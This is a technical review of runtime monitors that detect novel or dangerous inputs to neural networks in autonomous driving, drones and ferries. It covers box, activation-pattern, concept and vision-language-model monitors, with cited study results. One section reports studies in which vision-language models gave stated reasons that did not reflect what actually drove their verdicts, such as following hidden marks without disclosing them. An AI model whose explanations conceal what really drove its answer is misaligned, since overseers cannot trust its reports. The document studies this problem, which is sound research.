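In active monitoring, a person looks at each flagged image and supplies the correct label. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, use the answers to adjust the monitor and to train a copy of the network on new classes. They replace the yes-or-no box test with a distance:

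d = max over all units i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

Here pᵢ is the new value of unit i, cᵢ is the centre of a cluster and rᵢ is half the width of its box. The stop-sign box from the earlier example is centred at (0.55, 0.25) and has half-widths of 0.35 and 0.15. For the input (0.5, 0.7), the two ratios are 0.14 and 3, so the distance is 3. The alarm limit starts at 1, the edge of the box. The person who labels the image also receives the distance, which indicates how unusual the network's internal values were.

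If too many alarms turn out to be false, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the limit for the class concerned. When it has collected enough labelled examples of a new class, the copy of the network learns that class.

Lukina and colleagues used this procedure to compare several monitors, starting with about half the classes known. The table shows precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

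| Images | Distance | Boxes | Softmax below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| German traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The plain boxes did worse than the network's own confidence on three of the five datasets. On the clothing dataset, their precision was barely above the 0.50 that random alarms achieved. The comparison doesn't measure detection alone, because the set of known classes grew during each run, at different speeds for different monitors. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a readable rule is more accurate.

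A reviewer can easily read the record of an active monitor, which contains each flagged image, the network's answer, the distance and the person's label. The record contains no missed novelties, because nobody labels an image that the monitor accepts. The monitor can therefore raise its limit in response to false alarms, but it cannot lower the limit again in response to missed novelties.

For most collections, Lukina and colleagues allowed one question for every 20 training images. At ten frames per second, that rate would mean 1,800 questions an hour. They assume that a person answers in real time and note that time-critical systems would have to postpone the questions and the retraining. A car would need to start its fallback first and leave the questions for later, so active monitoring would improve the monitor between drives.

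### Patterns of active and inactive units

An older monitor, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), records only whether each ReLU unit is on (1, a positive output) or off (0, an output of zero). Four units with outputs of 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0 give the pattern 1010. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. It raises a warning when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ units.

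The test used a digit classifier with 40 monitored units. The 10,000 test images were all ordinary digits, and the network misclassified 119 of them.

| Units allowed to differ (γ) | Warnings | Warnings about misclassified images | Misclassified images without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Allowing two differences made the warnings more reliable, but 100 of the 119 mistakes then passed without a warning. Each stored pattern then matched 821 patterns: itself, 40 with one difference and 780 with two.

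A second test, on stop signs, gave a better result at γ = 3, where 54.5 percent of the warnings were for misclassified images. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, which would make this 6 of 11 warnings. Neither test contained unknown classes, so the results measure how well the monitor finds the network's mistakes on images of known classes, not how well it detects novelties.

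Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because it gives a "sure guarantee" that a flagged pattern is unseen. A reviewer can confirm this by searching the stored patterns, and can count how many units differ from the closest one. But an unseen pattern does not necessarily mean that the network has made an error. At γ = 0, the network had classified 684 of the 766 flagged digits correctly.

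Small disturbances can also switch a unit on or off if its value is near zero. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) addresses this by calculating the range of values each unit could take under a limited disturbance and storing all the resulting patterns. This guarantees that such disturbances of the training images cause no alarm. Like the theorems about false alarms in conformal testing, the guarantee does not limit the number of missed novelties.

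### What a range on a hidden unit means

The rule "unit 2 must lie between 0.1 and 0.4" is clear, but unit 2 may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, because training does not tie units to concepts. The unit might respond to red borders, to a combination of red borders and blurred backgrounds, or to something without a name. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, conclude that rules about neuron values remain opaque and give engineers little information about the safety of the whole system.

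That judgement is too harsh for proofs about the network's output, which do not require interpreting the units, but it is fair for the hazard analysis. An engineer who reads that the limit is 0.4 cannot tell whether the monitor will accept a mattress on the road.

The number of rules is also an obstacle. With one box per class, the classifier with 40 watched units and ten digits needs 800 limits. A network with 84 watched units and 43 types of traffic sign needs 7,224, and clustering multiplies that number. A person cannot picture what so many limits permit together, even though a computer can check them all.

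Some units have a recognisable meaning. For example, researchers have found units in image networks that respond to curves. But many units respond to several unrelated things, so a developer cannot assume that a monitored unit stands for one concept.

Box monitors would be much more useful to a reviewer if every watched unit had one clear meaning. If tests showed that unit 2 measures the amount of red near the edge of a sign, an alarm at 0.7 would mean that the image has more red there than any stop sign in training. A developer could check this by recolouring the image. Developers would have to run such tests for each unit, and a unit might measure one thing when its value is positive and another when it is negative. A range from −0.3 to 0.4 would cover both meanings in one rule, whereas an on-off pattern would separate them.

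To gain accuracy, some monitors also set limits on combinations of units instead of single units. Lukina and colleagues first convert the unit values into weighted combinations of many units, because this separates the classes better. A limit on such a combination would be hard to interpret even if every unit had a clear meaning.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, train a network to place familiar inputs inside a sphere, using a few labelled anomalies to keep unfamiliar ones out. They call the detector intrinsically interpretable because the sphere's centre and radius correspond exactly to weights in the last layer. A reviewer can read these values and verify how far any input lies from the centre. However, the distance is measured in a learned space whose dimensions have no assigned meaning, so the reviewer can tell that an input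 is far from the familiar ones but not how it differs from them.

### Named attributes and concepts

Other researchers start with quantities that people already understand. Schneider, Antensteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Semantic Attributes*, trained a network to describe an object with nine numbers: its length, width, "edginess", rotation, horizontal and vertical position, and amounts of red, green and blue. The training images were all artificial. Each showed a coloured shape with the outline

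|x/l|ᵉ + |y/w|ᵉ = 1

where l and w set the length and width and e sets the edginess. With e = 2 the outline is an ellipse, and larger values make it more like a rectangle. Because a program drew the shapes, the correct nine numbers were known for every image.

Schneider and colleagues then applied the network to photographs of 13 types of screw, treating one type at a time as unfamiliar. The novelty score was an object's Mahalanobis distance from the closest known type. Detection was good for some types and poor for others, and the attributes showed why. One poorly detected type closely resembled a known type in shape and colour. An error map cannot explain a missed novelty in this way when the autoencoder rebuilds the input well.

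A reviewer can also test these attributes independently, for example by measuring a screw and comparing its length with the network's estimate. Not all nine attributes passed such tests. Schneider and colleagues found the edginess values hard to interpret and suspected that inaccurate outlines were the cause. Simply averaging the colours in the photograph separated the screw types better than the network's own colour values did.

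The larger problem is that the list can leave out properties that would reveal a defect. A screw with a stripped thread can have the same length, width and colour as an intact one, so the nine numbers would be nearly identical. Schneider and colleagues plan to describe an object's separate parts, which would help with some defects, but someone must still choose which parts and properties to include.

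A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to concepts such as "has wheels" or "has a scratch". One part of the model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and a second part makes the decision from those estimates alone. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds such a detector and uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to label the concepts in the training images. A person can read the estimates behind each decision and change one to see whether the decision changes.

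The concept estimates may carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. If "has wheels" is 0.91 for every car and 0.97 for every truck, a reviewer reads both as "wheels present", but the second part of the model can use the small difference to tell cars from trucks. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a unit can predict its concept and still carry unrelated information, and they propose a training term that penalises this extra information. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise warns that accurate final decisions do not show that the model detects the concepts faithfully. A reviewer therefore has to test the concept estimates separately, for example with images of wheels on objects that are neither cars nor trucks.

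Developers can also add concepts to a finished network. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, attaches a simple model to one of the network's layers and trains it on a few labelled images to locate a concept such as an eye. A monitor can then check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "if A, then B" is the smaller of 1 and 1 − A + B. If the added model finds an eye with a value of 0.9 but the network reports a person with a value of 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.3, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

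In Schwalbe's experiments, such rules uncovered a substantial number of errors during operation. The rule comes from knowledge about the world, unlike a range on an unnamed unit, so a safety engineer can judge whether it is sensible. It does not help with an obstacle that has no eyes, and it fails when the eye model and the person detector both miss the same person, which can happen because they share the network's earlier layers.

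Some checks need only the network's output. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor that divides the camera image into regions and lists the object sizes that occurred in each region during training. It raises an alarm if the network reports a pedestrian of a size or in a place not on the list. SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians is similar. A reviewer can read every entry, but the monitor has nothing to check when the network reports no object.

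### Prototypes of driving conditions

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) learn rules about the conditions in which a vision network makes mistakes. They describe each image by properties such as weather, scene, time of day and contrast, and record whether the network was right. Their monitor groups similar conditions around prototypes, or typical examples. One prototype is a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67, and its rule predicts no mistakes.

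New conditions belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1:

μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

Here d is the distance from the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. μ is 1 at the prototype and 0.2 at a distance of 2σ.

A reviewer can look at the photograph that represents a prototype, read its rule and check how often the network was wrong in that group. If it made 20 mistakes in 1,000 images, for example, the measured error rate is 2 percent, or 2.9 percent after allowing for sampling error at 95 percent confidence. Engineers writing the safety case can compare this figure with the rate allowed in the hazard analysis. Salvi and colleagues build such a safety case for an example driving function. They report that their monitor improved safety more than other current monitors on recordings of real driving, while keeping the system available.

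The calculation treats the 1,000 images as independent, but consecutive video frames are not. The rules are also more complicated than they appear from the prototypes, because each prediction is a learned weighted sum of the conditions.

The rules' main weakness in detecting semantic novelty is that they describe the surroundings instead of the objects in them. If a person is lying on a city street on a clear day, the conditions match the prototype exactly and the monitor accepts the network's output. The monitor that Aslam and colleagues tested in a parking lot did flag a person lying down.

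### Direct checks of the operational design domain

The most readable monitor compares measured conditions with the operational design domain. For a system like SMIRK, the rule might require a speed of at most 70 km/h, no rain and a position on a mapped rural road. A reviewer can check each limit against the specification and test it on both sides, for example at 69 and 71 km/h.

Engineers can also derive these limits from a hazard analysis, which they cannot do with a threshold on the mean squared error. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts with possible accidents, traces their causes and derives the conditions that matter. It then describes the domain as a formal hierarchy in which weather includes rain, fog and snow, and each condition has measurable attributes with a unit and a permitted range. A computer can check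 this description for contradictions, and a reviewer can trace each limit back to the accident it is meant to prevent.

Where a sensor can measure a condition, checking its reading against a limit may be better than using an autoencoder. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated braking test, the autoencoder took almost a second on average to detect rain heavier than any in its training images. A rain sensor with its limit set at the heaviest rain in training could have raised the alarm at its first reading above that limit.

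Developers can also learn the limits from simulations. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method that runs a trained control system in a simulator and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the system will leave its domain. The method then searches for counterexamples, which trigger further simulations. A reviewer can follow each branch of the finished tree, but the tree's accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving.

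The checks cover only what the specification mentions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Dario and colleagues add that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. A mattress on a rural road in clear daylight violates none of the limits above. Dario and colleagues therefore treat three kinds of monitoring as complementary: domain checks, detectors of inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the network itself is about to fail.

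Some conditions in the specification also can't be measured with a simple sensor. A car can measure its speed and position, but it needs the camera to recognise road works or the type of road. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) investigates vision-language models for recognising such conditions. The limits in such a monitor remain readable, but the measurements come from another neural network. If that network classifies fog as a clear sky, the check will pass when it should fail.

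## The case for monitors that describe the scene in words

Some Tesla cars have braked for a stop sign that was only a picture on a roadside billboard. The training images probably contain both billboards and stop signs, so an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct both, and its reconstruction error would likely stay low. The network it guards also identifies the object correctly, because the picture does show a stop sign. Even a monitor built on named concepts could recognise "billboard" and "stop sign" but have no rule for the two appearing together.

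Some researchers conclude that a monitor needs general knowledge of what things mean, for example that drivers do not obey advertisements. Language models learn much of this knowledge from text, and vision-language models can apply it to images.

### Asking a language model about each object

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call the billboard a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Their monitor checks the camera image twice a second. An object detector turns the image into a list of short descriptions, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard". A language model then evaluates whether each object is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre, before classifying the scene as normal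 or anomalous.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator on 16 pictures of stop signs, 19 trucks carrying traffic lights and 15 strange objects such as an elephant. The monitor flagged 46 of the 50 anomalies, including 15 of the 16 stop signs. A detector based on the object detector's uncertainty flagged 15 of the 50, and one based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 24.

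The count of 46 overstates how well the monitor performed, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. The monitor also raised alarms in 22 percent of the observations without an anomaly, which at two checks a second would mean almost 1,600 false alarms an hour. Many of the errors began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and the false alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

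A second experiment compared the language model with an autoencoder. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. When the object resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, the language model flagged 86 percent of the scenes and the autoencoder 51 percent. When the object looked clearly different, the language model flagged 16 percent and the autoencoder 24 percent.

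The language model had two advantages over the autoencoder in this test. It received correct written descriptions instead of images, and its instructions were to flag anything that resembled a block or bowl. The autoencoder had only the image and no information about the task. The result supports the view that detecting semantic anomalies requires knowledge of the task, but it does not show how well the language model would do if it started from a camera image.

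The same kind of monitor flagged only 9 percent of the mistakes made by the car's object detector, while the uncertainty-based detector flagged 80 percent at a similar false alarm rate. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using language models alongside conventional detectors.

### A fast comparison that calls a slower model

A large language model can respond too slowly for a moving vehicle. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measured an average response time of 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with written reasoning. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 262 metres in that time. Their system therefore checks every observation with a fast detector and calls the slow model only after an alarm.

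The fast detector works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or image, in such a way that similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The robot stores the embeddings e₁, e₂ and so on of scenes that it has already handled safely. A new scene with embedding e receives the score

s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is high when no stored scene is very similar to the new one. The threshold is a percentile of the stored scenes' own scores, usually the 95th. Each stored scene is scored against only the others, because it would match itself perfectly.

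Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the robot had stored (1, 0) for a traffic light at a junction and (0, 1) for a truck. A truck carrying a traffic light might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its similarities to the stored scenes are 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is −0.8, which is above a threshold of −0.9 and would raise an alarm. A linear autoencoder that rebuilt both stored points exactly would also rebuild this mixture with zero error.

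After an alarm, the slower language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. In one real drone flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

The robot also has to stay safe while it waits for the language model's answer. Its planner continuously computes a path to each fallback, such as an alternative landing site, and makes all the paths start with the same movements. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared part, usually slowing down, so that it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23 percent of cases.

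Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback if the language model answers within the allowed time, a feasible plan existed at the start, and the robot moves as its motion model predicts. The proof does not cover anomalies that the fast detector misses or wrong decisions by the language model. In a test with written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and dismissed the rest.

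### What the embeddings respond to

In CARLA, the fast detector caught 95 percent of anomalies with 5 percent false alarms when it embedded correct text descriptions of the objects. When it embedded the camera images directly, it caught 86 percent at the same false alarm rate. But the stored scenes included ordinary images from the same routes where the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues stored only images from other routes, false alarms rose to 57 percent. Image embeddings mix meaning with appearance, so the detector can flag an unfamiliar street as an anomaly, much as an autoencoder can.

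Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, found a similar problem when they compared small patches of each image with stored patches. This method caught 57 percent of the frames with strange objects but only 4 percent of those with a stop sign on a billboard. In one scene with a truck carrying a traffic light, it marked only the truck, whose model did not appear in the stored images. Comparing whole objects instead of patches, and ignoring very small detections, raised the detection rate for the billboard frames to 17 percent.

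They also gave individual frames to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, and it caught 12 percent of the billboard frames. This is far below the 15 of 16 that Elhafsi and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. If its errors were independent, a monitor that catches 12 percent of frames would have a 72 percent chance of raising at least one alarm over ten frames (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower because errors cluster in similar frames.

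### The same design on a boat

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted the two-speed design to a small autonomous ferry. A draft code of the International Maritime Organization would require such vessels to detect when they leave their operational design domain, to enter a fallback, and to let a human take over at any time. The right fallback on the water can depend on what an object means. For example, a small blue and white flag may indicate that divers are below.

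For the fast alarm, a vision-language model writes one sentence about each camera image, and the monitor compares the sentence's embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary images. It raises an alarm if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.7625. In a small test, the monitor caught all 10 anomalies and raised false alarms on about 4 percent of ordinary images. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 percent, and the anomalies were edited images, such as a dock on fire.

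A second vision-language model then picks one of several short paths that a separate program has already checked for open water, or keeps the boat in place. In 68 percent of trials on 40 harbour scenes, the best model chose a path that most human raters found acceptable. Always staying in place would have been acceptable in 45 percent of the scenes.

In five runs at sea with a real boat and a diver's flag, the system selected a path, the boat followed it, and an operator on shore took over with a joystick. The researchers raised the alarm by hand, so the runs tested the response and not the detector. The model needed about 30 seconds to choose a path.

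### Making the model fast enough

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tried to make a vision-language model fast enough to monitor the road continuously. Their monitor uses a model with 7 billion weights that NVIDIA trained for robotics. It labels five-second stretches of video "Anomaly" or "Normal". Faster calculation methods cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to about 500 milliseconds, which allows one or two checks a second.

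Storing a network's weights in fewer bits can speed it up. The table compares 16-bit weights with 4-bit weights in the NF4 format, on clips that British learner drivers use to practise hazard perception.

| Result | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught, of 66 | 51 (77.3%) | 7 (10.6%) |
| False alarms, of 180 normal cases | 84 | 18 |
| Share of all answers correct | 59.8% | 68.7% |
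| Time per answer | 0.485 s | 0.436 s |

The compressed model missed almost nine in ten hazards, yet its overall accuracy was higher because most cases were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. A developer who checked only accuracy and speed would have chosen it. The same format had worked slightly better than an 8-bit alternative on still photographs of road damage, so that test did not reveal the failure on video.

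The 16-bit version is not ready for use in a car either. Runwal and colleagues used a hazard analysis to set two targets. The monitor should catch at least 90 percent of hazards, and at least 80 percent of its alarms should be correct. On video, only 38 percent of its alarms were correct. They count the 80 percent target as met because 82.8 percent of alarms were correct on the photographs, but in that test the monitor found fewer than half of the damaged roads. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

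### Comparing what the car did with what the scene required

A stop sign pictured on a billboard is harmless if the car drives past it. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues therefore judge the car's action, not just the scene, in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026).

They base 42 of their 112 scenarios on documented incidents, several involving robotaxis. They cite a December 2023 National Public Radio report on driverless cars that repeatedly interfered with San Francisco fire crews. They also cite a 2026 recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them drive onto a flooded road, and a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an automated vehicle in Austin, Texas, that passed a school bus while students were boarding.

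The monitor gives a vision-language model a short video clip that ends before the car's decisive action. The model outputs whether a safe driver should continue, slow, stop or wait next. A separate calculation estimates and categorizes the car's actual movement. The model then uses a fixed rule to compare that movement with the recommended action.

| Action the scene requires | Movements that count as normal |
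|---|---|
| Continue or slow | continued, slowed |
| Stop | stopped, waited |
| Wait | waited |

In one clip, a car on a motorway stopped because of a billboard showing a stop sign. The model wrote of the sign, "Since it is only an image, it commands no action", and chose "continue". Because the car had stopped, the monitor flagged an anomaly.

This monitor classified 83.0 percent of 235 video clips correctly. The same model got 74.5 percent right when it classified the video in a single step, without the movement data or the rule. The two-step monitor caught 77.3 percent of the 110 anomalies, while the single-step version caught 53.6 percent. The two-step monitor also raised more false alarms on the 125 normal clips, 15 compared with 9.

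Another AI model generated all the clips, including those based on real incidents. Adejumo and colleagues tested more than 30 versions of their instructions on the same clips and chose one, which probably makes the scores too favourable. The chosen version tells the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which is a direct hint for scenes like the billboard.

A variant in which a person marked the decisive moment in each clip was 82.1 percent accurate. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The monitor was therefore weakest on the type of error behind two of the incidents that motivated it, the flooded road and the school bus.

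The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. It also evaluates movements that have already happened. To prevent an accident, it would have to check the car's planned path within a second or two. Adejumo and colleagues have not tested this.

### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Supporters often call these monitors interpretable because their output can include reasons. A reviewer can compare the sentence "the stop sign is on a billboard" with the camera image, whereas an autoencoder's error map shows only where the image differs from its reconstruction.

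But a sentence can be true of the scene without being the reason for the verdict. Explanations of an autoencoder's alarms have the same faithfulness problem. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the reasons their language model gave often copied those in its instructions' examples. In one case it accepted a stop sign on a billboard, giving the reason that the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". When they listed the same objects in a different order, the model reversed its verdict. The order therefore affected the decision but was not part of the stated reason.

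Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested for hidden influences more systematically. They asked vision-language models about the colours of shapes in images and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. They kept 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without the marks. When the marks were added, the model chose the suggested wrong answer in 44, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes and did not mention them in 2 of those 8.

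When the researchers added a written hint for the wrong answer that the marks already suggested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the suggestions in 49 of the 50 scenes and mentioned at least one of them in 43. It usually mentioned only the written hint. A reviewer who judged the model by how fully it disclosed such influences would have trusted it more, even though it had become less reliable.

A monitor can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Ronecker and colleagues describe an image in which GPT-4o correctly reported an anomaly but attributed it to a truck's position rather than to the traffic light the truck was carrying. Christensen and colleagues found that models sometimes gave sensible advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear, without recognising the hazard. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also reports the opposite case, in which every step of the reasoning matches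 the image but the final answer is wrong.

The need for speed makes the problem worse. Runwal and colleagues limited their video monitor to a one-word answer to keep it fast, so it gives no reason for that answer. A developer could prompt it for a reason afterwards, but that would be a post-hoc explanation.

The model that writes the description is also far larger than the autoencoder it would replace. Rausch and colleagues' best autoencoder for digits has a little under a million weights, while the model that Adejumo and colleagues used has 27 billion, roughly 29,000 times as many. An autoencoder for road scenes would be larger than one for digits, but its developers would at least know which images it was trained on. A manufacturer that uses another company's vision-language model usually doesn't know what images that model was trained on, which makes it harder to argue that the monitor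 and the guarded network will fail on different inputs.

### Using a reason without trusting it

Defenders can reply that a stated reason is useful even if nobody knows whether it is faithful, because other parts of the system can check it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) tried this with Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes down what the car should do and why, and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

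In 150 pairs of reasons and paths, a third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle described as ahead that was in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

A mismatch between a path and its written reason is therefore a useful warning sign, whatever produced the reason. It is far from a complete safeguard, since 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe and two unsafe paths matched their reasons. The check also assumes that the reason is sound, which people had to verify by hand in this study.

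Faithfulness also varies between models. Yu and colleagues cite results from VLADriveBench, a set of simulated driving tests, in which Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning affected its driving but another model, ORION, drove independently of its written reasoning. A developer can run such a test before relying on a model's stated reasons.

Defenders also reply that the surrounding system can limit what the language model decides. In Adejumo and colleagues' monitor, the rule in the table determines the verdict from the expected action and the car's movement. An ordinary program could apply it, and a reviewer could read the whole rule, so only the expected action would depend on the opaque network. On the ferry, the model can choose only among paths that another program has checked, and an operator can override it.

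These limits reduce the harm from a bad choice of fallback, but they help less when the model fails to recognize a problem. In Sinha and colleagues' design, the robot then resumes its normal plan, as it would have without a monitor.

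## Whether novelty alarms prevent failures, and how the detectors compare

An alarm about an unusual image prevents accidents only if the guarded network fails on such images. Several groups have tested this, mostly in driving simulators. Fewer have tested whether a monitor with readable rules detects less than an autoencoder.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

An image can be known or novel, and the guarded network can handle it correctly or incorrectly. The table gives an example of each combination for a network that reads traffic signs.

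| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known input | reads a clear stop sign | misreads a half-hidden stop sign like those in training |
| Novel input | reads a stop sign in unusually bright light | labels a cow as a stop sign |

A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm for every input in the bottom row, so it interrupts the car even though the network has read the bright sign correctly. It also accepts the half-hidden sign, which the network has misread.

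Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong answers it rejects and how many of its right answers it accepts. They regard novelty detection as a stand-in for this task. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts their standard.

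Part of their argument is that novelty has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 percent. Nobody can say at which step the photographs became novel, although each answer can be checked against the correct label.

Guérin and colleagues also measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would miss. They simulated the detector in 54 tests that mixed familiar and novel images, using labels that recorded which were which. When the novel images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the novel images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many of the classifier's correct answers.

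The 7 percent depends on how common novel images are. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes. A classifier with 93.7 percent accuracy on familiar images makes 630 errors on them and 10,000 on the new classes, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94 percent of all errors. If only 100 images come from new classes, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14 percent. New classes are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic than in these tests, so a car's classifier could still make most of its errors without a warning, even with a perfect novelty detector.

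A good reply to this argument is that testing a monitor on errors requires labelled examples of them, which nobody has for unforeseen objects. An alarm can also be justified when the network's answer was correct, because a right answer on a novel input may be luck. Guérin and colleagues recommend including novel images in tests of error detection. Developers could then report missed errors separately for known and novel inputs, since a combined figure would change with the proportion of novel inputs in the test.

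### Predicting crashes in a simulator

A wrong output does not always cause an accident. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that a camera frame has no single correct steering angle, because the best angle depends on factors such as speed. So they tested whether reconstruction error predicts crashes and departures from the road.

They trained three steering networks on three simulated tracks in sunny weather, and all three networks could drive several laps in those conditions without crashing. They then recorded 72 runs at up to 30 miles per hour. Nine were in the same sunny weather, and the others added darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination.

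Their monitor, SelfOracle, averages the reconstruction error over recent frames. To set its threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on familiar images and chose the value that 5 percent of such errors should exceed. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 54 metres in four seconds.

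The next table gives the results for a variational autoencoder in the runs with unfamiliar conditions.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 405 windows | 1,027 windows |
| No alarm | 121 windows | 7,622 windows |

The monitor predicted 77 percent of the failures. A failure followed 28 percent of the alarms but only 1.6 percent of the windows without an alarm, so reconstruction error did help predict failures. Still, most alarms came when the network was handling the unusual weather without failing. The true share of alarms followed by a failure is lower than 28 percent, because Stocco and Calzana counted each run of consecutive false alarms only once.

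False alarms occurred in 12 percent of safe windows in unfamiliar conditions and 4.6 percent in sunny weather. The detailed results do not support pairing the 77 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, as the paper's introduction does. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in sunny weather to 0.2 percent, but the monitor then predicted 56 percent of the failures.

The comparison also confirms that AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs in use. A recurrent network that predicted each frame from earlier ones had an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924. But at the threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate, the recurrent network predicted only 10 percent of the failures.

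Novelty coincided with danger partly because of the study's design. The networks did not crash in familiar weather, so every failure happened in conditions absent from training. The weather also worsened gradually, which Stocco and Calzana suggest may explain why their predictions stayed fairly good even six seconds ahead.

The recordings were scored after the runs, and no alarm slowed a car, so the experiment measured how well alarms predict failures but not whether they prevent them. A car that slowed after every alarm might have avoided many of the 405 failures, but it would also have slowed unnecessarily more than a thousand times.

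### Failures in familiar conditions

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) also studied failures on familiar inputs. They used a program to damage steering networks in realistic ways, for example by mislabelling some training data, and ran the damaged networks in sunny weather. The camera images looked normal, but the cars left the road. The damaged networks caused two thirds of the 349 failures in the study, and unfamiliar weather caused the rest.

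Their monitor uses attention maps, a type of saliency map that shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the map is

M(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x

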